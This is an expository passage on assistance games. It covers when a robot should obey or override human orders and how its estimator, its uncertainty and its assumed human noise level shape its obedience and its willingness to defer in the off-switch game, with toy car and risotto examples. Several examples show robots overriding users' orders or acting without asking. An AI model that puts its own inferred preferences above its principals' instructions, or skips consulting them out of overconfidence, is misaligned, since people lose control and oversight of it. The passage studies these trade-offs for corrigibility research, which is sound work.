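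The theorem gives the limit of obedience, which obedience can approach from above or below. Obedience falls if the robot knows little at the start, because the first orders then determine what it does. A robot that starts with strong opinions can override too much at first and become more obedient as it learns. For example, the car that starts out 95% sure of comfort drives every first ride gently. Since 77% of its passengers order a gentle first ride, its obedience is 0.77 in round 1 and has to rise to reach 0.8.

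### Full obedience is best only for a rational human

According to Theorem 3, the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational, meaning she always orders the best action.

If the person giving orders is rational, each order rules out every set of weights under which another action would have been better. The current order is therefore the best action under every remaining set, and also under their average, so the robot obeys. For example, a rational passenger's first order would show whether she prefers comfort, and the car would never have a reason to doubt her later.

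The other direction uses Theorem 2. If the optimal robot always obeys, its advantage is zero in every round. Its advantage also approaches the largest possible advantage, so the largest possible advantage must approach zero too. This means that her orders are almost always optimal. Her way of giving orders doesn't change over time, so they were optimal from the start.

This direction holds only if the orders carry information. Suppose the passenger picks rides by tossing a coin, and the car knows it. The car learns nothing from her orders, so its odds stay even and both rides always look equally good. Obeying her forever is then as good as anything else the car could do, although she is about as irrational as a passenger can be. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the posterior mean converges on the true weights, which also requires a prior that doesn't rule them out. A noisily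 rational human whose noise level is finite reveals something with each order, as long as the options vary enough for her choices to reflect all of her weights.

### Ten actions and ten features

Milli and colleagues also simulated the model with options that change every round. At the start of each run, they drew ten weights from a standard Gaussian, and in every round they drew ten new features for each of ten actions. The simulated human had a noise level of $\beta=2$. Because the options are always new, the robot can't simply count votes. It has to infer which weights would explain all of her choices so far and apply them to actions it has never seen.

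The simulated robot used a maximum likelihood estimate rather than the posterior mean, so the simulations illustrate Theorem 2 more directly than Theorem 1. This estimate also makes the robot especially obedient at the start. Over 100 rounds, Milli and colleagues' curves show a positive autonomy advantage that climbs towards its maximum, while obedience declines towards the share of orders that are optimal. The curves follow the same pattern as the table but without the bumps, because the evidence hardly ever ties exactly with ten actions and ten features.

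Another simulation compared humans with noise levels of 1, 2, 5 and 10, at the start and after 10, 100 and 500 rounds. The noisier the human, the higher the advantage eventually became, and the longer it took to get there.

We can roughly calculate how high that level can be. For a given set of weights, the values of the ten actions are Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of about 3.08 on average. The best of ten draws is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so always choosing the best action is worth about 4.7 points per round. Completely random orders are worth 0 on average, so the advantage over obeying can be at most about 4.7 points. At $\beta=10$ the human's orders are worth about 0.9 points on average, so a robot that has learned her weights perfectly gains about 3.9 points over obeying her.

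### Why a noisier human offers more, but later

Once the robot knows the weights, it picks the best action however badly the human gives orders. Its advantage is the gap in value between that action and the one she orders, so it is larger when her orders are worse. But worse orders are also weaker evidence about the weights. An order from a passenger who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4, while one from a passenger who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. The less reliable passenger also contradicts herself more often, and her conflicting orders cancel out. Together these effects make the car's evidence, measured in log odds, build up about ten times more slowly.

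The table below gives exact figures for a car that uses the majority rule. The middle columns show how much more often this car picks the right ride than a blindly obedient car does. The last column shows the expected number of wrong rides over an unlimited number of rounds, which is $2p(1-p)/(2p-1)^2$ if $p$ is the share of orders that are right.

| Orders that are right | Gain in round 3 | Round 5 | Round 17 | Limit | Wrong rides in total |
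|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.096 | 0.142 | 0.197 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 60% | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.201 | 0.40 | 12 |

The car can gain little with the 95% passenger, and it gains nearly all of that within five rounds. It eventually gains twice as much with the 60% passenger as with the 80% passenger, but its gain with the 60% passenger is smaller until round 17. The car reaches nine-tenths of the possible gain by round 9 with the 80% passenger, but needs about 75 rounds to do so with the 60% passenger.

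A larger advantage doesn't mean the person is better off. A noisy passenger gains more mainly because her orders were so poor, and she gets about 12 wrong rides while the car is learning, compared with fewer than one for the 80% passenger.

The total number of wrong rides is finite in all three cases, and Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. Their robot intercepts a person's choice among any number of options and can substitute another. If the person's choices are independent and she picks the best option more often than any other, a robot that always takes her most frequent choice has a finite expected loss over all time. For the 80% passenger, their formula gives an upper bound of 5 wrong rides, well above the true figure of 0.89, whereas a car that always obeys her gets one ride in five wrong forever.

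### When one round affects the next

Part of Theorem 1 still holds in the full supervision POMDP, where actions have lasting effects. The robot can still follow a policy of blind obedience, so the best policy has at least as much total expected reward. The guarantee for each round no longer holds, because the robot may accept a loss now to gain more later. The robot also can no longer choose the best action from the posterior mean alone. An action can change which orders the robot hears next, and the value of those orders depends on how uncertain the robot is, which the mean doesn't show.

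Finding the best policy is also much harder. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a sequential version in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

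They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their own algorithm learns to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then searches ahead using those predictions. A simulated person working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 block actions. With the new assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the person needed 158 actions.

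The person in this game builds instead of giving orders, so obedience as Milli and colleagues define it doesn't apply directly. The assistant still treats her actions as evidence about what she wants. In one case it built the walls too high, and she broke one of the extra blocks. It inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself. A robot that took her correction literally would have left the rest for her to break.

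The assistant's simulated partner knew what she wanted to build, but Chan and colleagues consider someone who is still learning what she likes. She finds out how good an option is only when the robot carries it out, and the robot observes only her requests. In this setting, following the majority of her choices can fail. Suppose a commuter knows how good the motorway is and has tried the coast road once, in fog. She orders the motorway, the car takes it, and neither has a reason to change. She learns nothing more about the coast road, and the car receives only requests for the motorway. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair can get stuck this way with positive probability, so their average loss per round never goes to zero.

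The robot can fix this by occasionally overriding her. If it keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise follows her most frequent choice, the pair eventually settles on the best option. This works as long as her most frequent choice is the option that has had the best results so far.

Chan and colleagues also trained robots for a version in which the robot moves first, either picking an option or letting the person pick. These robots typically began by trying options for her, then watched what she chose, and finally picked what they took to be her favourite. So a robot that helps someone learn may act on its own at the beginning and the end and let her choose in between, rather than become steadily less obedient.

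A person's preferences can also change from round to round. Her old orders are then weak evidence of what she wants today, so the robot stops accumulating the evidence that lowers obedience in Milli and colleagues' model. The robot can still learn how best to respond to each of her actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for this case. The assistant in that paper sees the reward after each round, unlike the robot in Milli and colleagues' model.

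They compare the pair with the best fixed pair of strategies chosen with hindsight, which is a stricter standard than blind obedience. Over $T$ rounds, the pair earns at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what those strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and does so faster if the two share a code in advance. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The result assumes that her preferences don't change in response to what the assistant does. Benavoli and colleagues left the repeated version of their off-switch game to future work.

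### A rational human whom the robot does not follow

Theorem 3 depends on the orders naming the robot's own action, so it does not show that a robot with a correct prior will always do what a rational person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what can happen if the robot has to infer the goal from the person's own actions instead.

In one example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The robot assumes she acts as she would if she were working alone. Under that assumption, someone who wants A always places her block at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to choose the side or the top. A block at the side therefore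 doubles the odds of A.

Suppose the person wants A and places her block at the side. This doubles the odds of A, but if the robot started out more than two-thirds sure of B, it still thinks B is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and puts the last block at the side, which also completes B. Neither placement gets her A, even though she has made no mistake. In Milli and colleagues' model, she could have placed her block at the side and then ordered the robot to place its block there too. Only someone who wanted A would give that order, so a robot that knew she was rational would obey.

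Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that she chooses her block partly to inform it. Someone who wants B would then place her block on top, since that makes her goal obvious without hindering the task. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that she wants A. If she is close enough to perfectly rational, the robot becomes almost certain of her goal after one block, even if it initially gave that goal a probability of 1%. Their guarantee that this is optimal covers only tasks in which every goal has a distinct signal that doesn't hinder the task.

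The new interpretation can also lead the robot to build the wrong shape. Someone who wants B but isn't thinking about signals will place her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. The original robot, with its strong prior for B, would have built B every time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the more responsive robot gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That control is useful mainly to people who know how the robot will interpret their actions.

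## How does the method of estimation change how often the robot obeys?

In Milli and colleagues' model, the best robot averages the reward parameters over its posterior. This can take a lot of computation in complex environments, so a designer might choose an estimate that is easier to compute. Any estimate that converges on the true weights leads to the same obedience in the long run. The choice matters early on, when the robot has received only a few orders, and it matters more if the robot can decide whether to ask for an order.

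### Three estimates from one order

The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable, however rare those weights are among people. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable set of weights under the posterior, so it also takes the prior into account. The posterior mean, which the best robot uses, is the average of the weights under the posterior.

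Suppose a car has two kinds of passenger. Some slightly prefer comfort and value the gentle ride 1 point more than the brisk one. The others are in a hurry and value the brisk ride 4 points more. With a noise level of $\beta=2$, a passenger who prefers comfort orders the brisk ride by mistake 38% of the time, and one in a hurry orders it 88% of the time. A new passenger gets in and orders the brisk ride.

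| Passengers in a hurry | Maximum likelihood | MAP | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | obeys | overrides | overrides |
| 20% | obeys | overrides | obeys |
| 50% | obeys | obeys | obeys |

The maximum likelihood car only compares 88% with 38%, so it always concludes that she is in a hurry. If 20% of passengers are in a hurry, the order raises the probability that she is one of them to 37%. The MAP car assumes she is not in a hurry, because that is still more likely, and drives gently. The posterior mean car also accounts for the size of the possible gain and loss. A 37% chance of gaining 4 points outweighs a 63% chance of losing 1, so the brisk ride is better by 0.84 points on average. If only 5% are in a hurry, the order raises the probability to 11%, and the gentle ride is better by 0.45 points.

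The maximum likelihood car is the most obedient of the three, but when 5% are in a hurry, it loses an average of 0.45 points each time it obeys a brisk first order. The MAP car makes the opposite mistake when 20% are in a hurry, losing 0.84 points each time it overrides. The posterior mean does best on average in every row if the car has the right prior.

### Orders that no preference could justify

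Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if some set of weights would make it the best action, and dominated otherwise. Whichever method of estimation it uses, a robot that picks the best action under its estimate will never carry out a dominated order, because no estimate would make that order the best action.

Their example has three actions with features [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. The third action is best if the two weights have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. The middle action is never the only best action, but a noisily rational human whose weights add up to 1 will still order it about 31% of the time when $\beta=2$.

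The result in this example depends on how the robot breaks ties. The middle order is most probable when the weights add up to exactly zero, which is also when all three actions tie. A maximum likelihood robot that has heard only this order would therefore rate the actions equally, and it would obey if it broke ties in the human's favour. Moving the middle action to [−0.1, −0.1] removes the tie. The robot then estimates that the weights add up to slightly less than zero, and it carries out the first action instead.

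How often dominated orders occur depends on how many features the robot considers. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, so eight of ten actions are dominated. In Milli and colleagues' main simulations, which have ten random actions and ten features, no action is dominated, because ten random points in ten dimensions are all corners of the shape they span, and every corner is best in some direction. A robot can use how often it receives dominated orders to check whether its model is missing features.

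### Theorem 4 and the benefit of the doubt

Theorem 4 of Milli and colleagues concerns the first order from a noisily rational human. It has three parts:

- If the weights can be any real numbers, no maximum likelihood estimate exists after one order. If the robot limits the overall size of the weights to some sufficiently large number $K$, it obeys the first order exactly when that order is undominated.
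- If any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights obeys the first order, the maximum likelihood robot obeys it too.
- A robot that uses the MAP estimate or the posterior mean may override an undominated first order. The MAP robot may do so even when the posterior-mean robot obeys.

To prove the first part, we can take weights under which the order is the best action and multiply them all by a growing number. The differences in value between the actions grow, so the human becomes more likely to give this order. The probability approaches 1 without reaching it, which is why no set of weights is the most likely. But it passes one half, so if $K$ is large enough, the best estimate within the limit gives the order a probability of at least one half. A noisily rational human orders the best action most often, so the ordered action must be the best under that estimate. The second part follows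 because a robot of this kind obeys only undominated orders. Milli and colleagues leave out their counterexamples for the third part, but the example of the passenger who orders a brisk ride provides both.

A robot can override its owner's first order even if its prior doesn't favour any action. Suppose a speaker has three settings, with features for loudness and power saved: quiet [−2, 0], normal [0, 0.1] and loud [1, 0]. The robot's prior for each weight is a standard Gaussian, as in Milli and colleagues' simulations, and $\beta=2$. The owner orders the normal setting, which is best for someone who cares only about saving power. But her order is also weak evidence that she likes loudness, because she passed up the quiet setting, which is further from normal than the loud one. The posterior mean gives loudness a weight of about 0.14. The loud setting is then worth about 0.14 and the normal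 setting less than 0.01, so the robot turns the speaker up.

The maximum likelihood robot leaves the speaker at normal as long as $K$ is above about 4.5. Under the prior, only about one person in 30,000 has weights that large. The robot obeys because it is willing to explain its owner's order by an extremely strong desire to save power, not because it has any special trust in her judgement.

The theorem doesn't cover later orders, where the maximum likelihood robot can be less obedient than robots that use the prior. Suppose 5% of passengers are in a hurry, and a passenger orders two brisk rides and then a gentle one. These three orders are about 4% more probable if she is in a hurry than if she prefers comfort, so the maximum likelihood car overrides the gentle order. The cars that use the prior obey it, because by their estimate she still probably prefers comfort.

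With enough orders, the prior stops mattering. If a passenger orders only brisk rides, the posterior-mean car overrides just the first order, while the MAP car overrides the first three. Milli and colleagues favour maximum likelihood because it tends to make the robot obey before it has learned much, and because the robot's actions stay the same even if it has the wrong noise level.

### When the robot has to ask

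If a robot always receives an order, we can't tell whether it would have asked for one. In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's comparisons between pairs of options, proposes a new option to replace the current one, and decides whether to defer to her.

In the running example, the options are risotto recipes that differ only in the amount of butter. The human prefers 6.5 units to 3.5, for instance, and 7 to 5. The robot's prior is a Gaussian process, which here is a probability distribution over curves relating the amount of butter to how much she likes the result. Her comparisons rule out some curves or make them less likely. The robot then has a best estimate of how much she likes each amount, and a measure of how unsure it is. It is usually less sure about amounts unlike any she has compared.

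Their main proposition covers four cases:

| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | deferring is never optimal | depends on the uncertainty and the noise |

The uncertainty here comes from a learning method, whereas the original game simply assumed it. The last case is easier to see if we rewrite their expected payoffs in terms of the difference in value between the new option and the current one. Let $m$ be the robot's estimate of that difference and $v$ its variance. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the human's judgement of each option. The gain from deferring over the better alternative is then

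$$D=\frac{v}{s}\,g\!\left(\frac{|m|}{s}\right)-|m|\,G\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{v+2\tau^2}$$

Here $g$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and $G$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The two terms have the same roles as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, and the first is zero when $v$ is zero.

If a robot estimates that the new recipe is better by 1 point, with a variance of 4 and $\tau=1$, it expects to gain about 0.26 points by deferring. If it keeps the same estimate but treats the variance as zero, it expects to lose about 0.24 points by deferring. The break-even variance is about 1.65.

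Benavoli and colleagues define a robot with no uncertainty as one that knows the human's utility perfectly. They add that the proposition depends only on whether the posterior is a single point, so a robot with a wrong point estimate is as unwilling to defer as one with a correct estimate.

They then simulated 1,000 cases. In each one, they drew a random utility curve, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and computed the decisions of four robots. One robot kept only the MAP estimate and never deferred. The other three each kept some measure of uncertainty and sometimes deferred. The first of these used a Laplace approximation (a bell curve fitted around the MAP estimate), the second used a more accurate bell curve fitted by expectation propagation, and the third used a skewed distribution that requires sampling. These three made similar decisions, though the robot with the skewed distribution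 came closest to the optimal ones.

The MAP robot's result follows from the proposition, so more runs wouldn't have changed it. The Laplace robot's result is more informative because the two robots have the same best estimate and differ only in variance. The variance alone therefore explains why the Laplace robot defers, and even the crudest approximation was enough to produce this effect.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't estimate people's utility with models that give only point predictions, such as standard neural networks. The proposition supports this for a robot that expects the human to err and is free to choose. If the robot believes the human never errs, deferring is exactly as good as its best alternative, so a rule to defer on ties is enough to make it defer. If asking had even a small disadvantage, the robot would choose the alternative instead.

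### How one estimate can be both obedient and unwilling to ask

A point estimate can make the robot very obedient in Milli and colleagues' model, but it stops the robot from ever deferring in Benavoli and colleagues' model. These results are compatible because the robot uses the estimate at different times. In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot receives an order whether or not it asks for one, and it updates its estimate before acting. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot has to decide whether to ask while it still has its old estimate.

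The same car can obey an order and later act without asking for one. Suppose 20% of passengers are in a hurry, and a passenger's first order is for the brisk ride. The maximum likelihood car infers that she is in a hurry and obeys. The next morning, it can either leave at once or ask her and accept her answer. It treats it as certain that the brisk ride is worth 4 points more to her, and it estimates a 12% chance that she would order the wrong ride. It therefore estimates that asking would lose her about 0.48 points on average, so it drives off briskly without asking.

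If she had called out "gentle" before the car left, it would have obeyed, because someone who prefers comfort is more than twice as likely to give one brisk order and one gentle order than someone who doesn't. The car doesn't ask her, even though her answer could change its decision, because it calculates the value of asking as if its current estimate were final.

The posterior-mean car also obeys the first brisk order, and the two cars are equally obedient on the first day, as Milli and colleagues define obedience. But the posterior-mean car still assigns a 63% probability to her preferring comfort. It calculates that asking the next morning is worth about 0.22 points more than leaving at once, so it asks. Under the rule from the off-switch game, a robot defers exactly when the human's answer would change its decision. The maximum likelihood car breaks this rule because its calculation omits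 the uncertainty that would make her answer useful.

### Are learned uncertainty estimates good enough?

Many language models learn from human preferences through a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they choose, and train the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. They usually assume that people choose between the two answers by the noisily rational formula. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

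Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, point out that current reward models usually give each answer a single score, which doesn't show whether the score is a confident judgement or a guess. A system that relied on such a score to decide whether to consult a person would have the same problem as the maximum likelihood car.

Researchers can add uncertainty estimates to these models. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of doing so. Two train several versions of part of the network and measure how much their scores differ. A third randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the scores change. The last puts a Gaussian prior on the final layer and uses a Laplace approximation, much as one of Benavoli and colleagues' robots does. The study used models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three sets of human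 preference data, the largest with about 273,000 comparisons.

No method was best throughout. Starting from a network that developers had already tuned to predict preferences helped more reliably than any choice of method. The predicted probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, typically differing from the actual rates by less than 10 percentage points on average. For example, answers given an 80% chance of being preferred were preferred roughly 80% of the time.

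A gap of that size can still change whether a robot asks. Take Rob, the assistant who is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel and mishears 2% of her answers. He books at once, because he expects asking to be worse by 0.32 points. Suppose he should have been only 80% sure, because the hotel is really worth between −20 and 80 to her. Asking would then have been better by about 1.3 points, but his overconfidence keeps him from seeing this.

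Confident mistakes matter most when a robot has to decide whether to ask, since it asks only when it is unsure. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two answers being compared don't overlap. As models grew larger, confident correct predictions increased faster than confident errors fell. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing gains from larger models to their greater overconfidence. It measures the quality of the estimates but doesn't test how well a system would do if it used them to decide when to ask.

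Pan and colleagues try to make the uncertainty estimate reliable for each case. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and they adjust the width of the ranges on data held back from training until the ranges contain the true score at the intended rate. They then give uncertain scores less influence in training. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. An ordinary reward model gives 20 points to a padded answer full of buzzwords and 8 to a useful one, so training rewards the padding and penalises the useful answer. On three preference datasets, they report better calibration and less exploitation of the reward model's errors.

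Their guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the data used to set the ranges. But they acknowledge that a language model in training produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and that the reward model scores these answers least reliably. A robot that used such ranges to decide when to ask would have the same problem in an unfamiliar situation, where a range that was too narrow would lead it to act without asking.

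## What if the robot misjudges how rational the human is?

In most of the examples so far, the robot knew how often the human makes mistakes. A real robot has to assume a noise level, and this assumption can determine whether it obeys.

### One order, two assumptions

Suppose a robot is 90% sure that its user prefers X to Y, and it assumes that her orders are right 80% of the time. She orders Y. The probability that she prefers Y and ordered correctly is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that she prefers X and ordered Y by mistake is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance that she prefers Y is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so the robot disobeys. If it instead assumes that her orders are right 95% of the time, the chance is 68% and it obeys.

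The robot switches to following the order when its trust in the order passes 90%, which is also its confidence in X. With two options and equal stakes, it follows an order it disagrees with only if it trusts the order more than its own opinion. The off-switch game has a similar switching point, where doubling the assumed β doubles the variance the robot needs before it defers.

A robot that assumes more noise also takes longer to give in when she repeats herself:

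| Assumed accuracy | One Y order multiplies the odds of Y by | Chance she wants Y after one order | Y orders in a row before the robot obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 6 |
| 80% | 4 | 31% | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 50% | 1 (a tie) |
| 95% | 19 | 68% | 1 |

If the robot assumes her orders are right 80% of the time but they are really right 95% of the time, it ignores a Y order that has a 0.68 probability of being right. If it assumes 95% but the true rate is 80%, it obeys a Y order that has only a 0.31 probability of being right. If her preferred option is worth 2 points more, either mistake loses her between 0.7 and 0.8 points on average. But she orders Y more often when she is less reliable, on 26% of first orders compared with 14%. Averaged over all first orders, trusting her too much therefore loses her 0.20 points, and trusting her too little loses her 0.10.

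The two errors harm different users. If the robot overestimates how rational its users are, those who prefer X get it on 80% of first orders instead of every time. If it underestimates their rationality, the one user in ten who prefers Y never gets it on her first order, though an obedient robot would have given it to her 95% of the time.

### Why the maximum likelihood robot is unaffected

By Theorem 5 of Milli and colleagues, a wrong noise level $\beta$ doesn't change the maximum likelihood robot's actions but can change the posterior-mean robot's. This is because the weights $\theta$ and the noise level enter the noisily rational formula only as the ratio $\theta/\beta$, so doubling both doesn't change the probability of any order. For example, a passenger with weights of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on comfort orders the gentle ride 73% of the time when $\beta=2$. She would order it just as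 often with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and $\beta=4$.

If $\beta^0$ is the true noise level and $\beta'$ is the one the robot assumes, its estimate therefore changes from $\hat\theta$ to

$$\hat\theta'=\frac{\beta'}{\beta^0}\,\hat\theta$$

A robot that assumes the human's choices are twice as noisy as they are infers that the human cares twice as much about everything. This doubles the estimated value of every action, so the best action stays the same.

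The posterior-mean robot also has a prior, which doesn't change with β. If the robot assumes more noise, it needs larger weights to explain the same orders, and those may be unlikely under its prior. If it believes the human is completely random, it relies only on its prior, and if it believes she is perfectly rational, her orders outweigh the prior. The robot that is 90% sure of X falls between these extremes and changes its action as the assumed accuracy passes 90%.

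A maximum likelihood robot in the same position would obey the Y order under any assumed accuracy above 50%, but obeying could still be the wrong choice. If her orders are really right 80% of the time, the Y order is probably a mistake.

Milli and colleagues suggest that Theorem 5 may help explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method equivalent to maximum likelihood with $\beta=1$, works well in practice. In simple environments where people are roughly noisily rational, getting the amount of noise right doesn't matter.

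### Where the rescaling argument fails

The argument works only if the robot can make the weights larger or smaller. Suppose a car assumes that every passenger either values the gentle ride 1 point more or is in a great hurry and values the brisk ride 10 points more. The actual passenger is in a hurry and has a noise level of 5, so she orders the brisk ride 88% of the time. The car assumes her noise level is 0.5. At that level, a passenger in such a hurry would almost never order a gentle ride, so each gentle order counts as much as about nine brisk ones. She gives only about seven brisk orders for every gentle one, so over many orders the car concludes that she prefers the gentle ride.

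The car therefore becomes certain that she prefers comfort, and drives gently on every trip. More orders only strengthen this belief. If it could have chosen any weights, it would have concluded that she values the brisk ride 1 point more, which underestimates her hurry but still leads it to choose the brisk ride.

The argument also assumes a single noise level for all orders. Suppose a passenger's orders are right 95% of the time in the morning and 60% of the time late at night. One gentle order in the morning is stronger evidence than seven brisk orders at night. A robot that assumes a single noise level gives every order equal weight, so after one gentle order in the morning and two brisk orders at night, it concludes that she prefers brisk driving, whatever noise level it assumes. If the robot started with even odds, the correct odds would be more than 8 to 1 that she prefers comfort.

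Finally, multiplying the parameters by a constant has to multiply the rewards by the same constant, as it does when the parameters are weights in a sum. This fails if the unknown parameter is the temperature a passenger likes in the car. Doubling it from 20 to 40 degrees changes which setting the passenger prefers, rather than doubling the value of every setting.

A robot that assumes the human makes no mistakes can permanently rule out her true preferences. In the simplest version of the risotto example from Benavoli and colleagues, the robot assumes that the cook never misjudges a pair of recipes, so each comparison rules out every utility curve that disagrees with it. If she mixes up a single pair, the robot rules out her true curve, and no later comparison can bring it back. Their noisy version avoids this because a mistaken comparison only makes the true curve less likely. But it treats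 the amount of noise as common knowledge, so the robot never has to infer it.

### Orders that are wrong more often than right

A noisily rational human still orders the best action more often than any other, but people can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose a passenger gets carsick on mountain roads, so a gentle ride there is worth 2 points more to her than a brisk one. She still orders the brisk ride 60% of the time because she wants to get the trip over with. Her orders are therefore right only 40% of the time, but the car assumes they are right 80% of the time.

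The car starts with even odds and follows the majority of her orders. On the first trip it obeys, so it has a 40% chance of picking the better ride. That chance falls to about 32% on the fifth trip and 20% on the seventeenth, and eventually reaches zero. By then the car is certain that she prefers the brisk ride, so it overrides all of her correct orders and carries out all of the mistaken ones.

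Blind obedience would have given her the better ride 40% of the time. She loses an average of 0.8 points per trip compared with blind obedience, while the car calculates that she gains 0.8. Its obedience is 0.6, the same as that of a car that has correctly learned the preferences of someone who is right 60% of the time, so the level of obedience doesn't reveal the problem.

The same thing happens with any assumed accuracy above 50%. If the car correctly assumed that her orders on these roads were right only 40% of the time, it would count each order for a brisk ride as evidence that she wants a gentle one. It would then learn what she wants as quickly as from a passenger who is right 60% of the time.

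The error may also disappear if the car learns a single preference for all roads and her orders on other roads are mostly right, since the correct orders can outweigh the mistaken ones. But many people want something different on mountain roads, so a designer might reasonably have the car learn that preference separately.

Repeated mistakes can make a robot too obedient instead. A child who presses the manual-mode button by accident may press it five times. If the car assumes that each press is 80% accurate and independent of the others, the five presses multiply the odds in favour of manual mode by about 1,000, which is enough to make a car that was 99% sure it should keep control hand it over.

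### Estimating the noise level from orders

The car on the mountain road expects about 80% of the orders to agree, but only 60% do. It could notice this and lower the accuracy it assumes for the passenger to 60%, but it would still pick the same ride. The orders fit equally well with a passenger who prefers the brisk ride and is right 60% of the time, or one who prefers the gentle ride and is right 40% of the time. The car can measure how consistent she is, but it needs another assumption to tell which orders are mistakes. Behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even favouring the simplest explanation is not enough to do so.

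The noise level is hard to estimate even if the human is noisily rational. If the robot can choose any weights, it can infer only the ratio $\theta/\beta$ from the orders, so a careless person with strong preferences looks the same to it as a careful person with weak ones.

The robot can solve this if it already knows one of the weights. Suppose a car knows that each minute saved is worth 1 point to its passenger, but not how much she dislikes the motorway. She orders the motorway half the time when it saves 4 minutes, so avoiding it must be worth 4 points to her. When it saves 8 minutes, she orders it 88% of the time. In the formula, 4 extra points produce that increase only if $\beta=2$. Researchers can do something similar in experiments by paying people for points. They then know the reward and can fit the noise to people's choices.

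### Which wrong models still lead to the right action

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which human errors a robot can tolerate if it assumes noisy rationality. They give the robot unlimited data and let it consider any reward function, so it can't have too few kinds of passenger to choose from. They judge what it learns by two standards.

Under the weaker standard, the robot only has to identify the best behaviour. It succeeds exactly when the human takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, which the carsick passenger does not do. The human's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as none is more common than the right choice.

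Under the stricter standard, the robot must also correctly rank all the other ways it could behave. It can then tolerate a wrong β but no other error. The difference matters when the best option isn't available. Suppose a passenger likes the motorway best and usually orders it. When she slips, she tends to pick the scenic route because it comes first on the menu, although she likes it less than the road through town. If the motorway closes, the robot will take the scenic route.

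A robot that assumes a perfectly rational human does worse by either standard, because it can't tolerate any error in its model.

In tasks with several steps, the robot also has to know how the human thinks her actions affect what happens next, and how much she discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate show that an error in either can make the robot behave wrongly. Neither matters in Milli and colleagues' repeated game, because each choice affects only one round.

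### Short-sighted and overconfident people

Many human errors come from the way people plan. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, and overestimating one's control over chance events. They use simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check the robot's inferences.

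The main test used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions, in which the simulated person had one of 64 possible sets of preferences. The robot watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about those preferences. When it wrongly assumed the person was noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

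One of their grid environments has a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A short-sighted person goes to the small reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider the larger one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the robot treats each step she takes towards the small reward as more evidence for this conclusion.

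In many cases, the robot did much better if its model of the person had the right kind of irrationality, even if the degree was wrong. Getting the kind right is easier than modeling the person exactly. A designer who knows that people tend to be short-sighted doesn't need to know how many steps ahead they plan.

When the robot knew both the kind and the degree of a person's irrationality, some irrational people taught it more than perfectly rational people did. Chan and colleagues also show this with a simulated driver who has four possible sets of preferences. They measure the robot's remaining uncertainty with a score that is about 1.39 if it has learned nothing. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two cars whatever her preferences were, and the score was 1.383. When she planned three steps ahead and cared a lot about speed, she overtook by going off the road.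 Her behaviour now revealed something about her preferences, and the score fell to 0.690.

These results are about what the robot believes, so they don't directly show how often it would override a person or how much that person would lose. But a robot that is confidently wrong about what someone wants will also override them at the wrong times.

### Does a small error in the model stay small?

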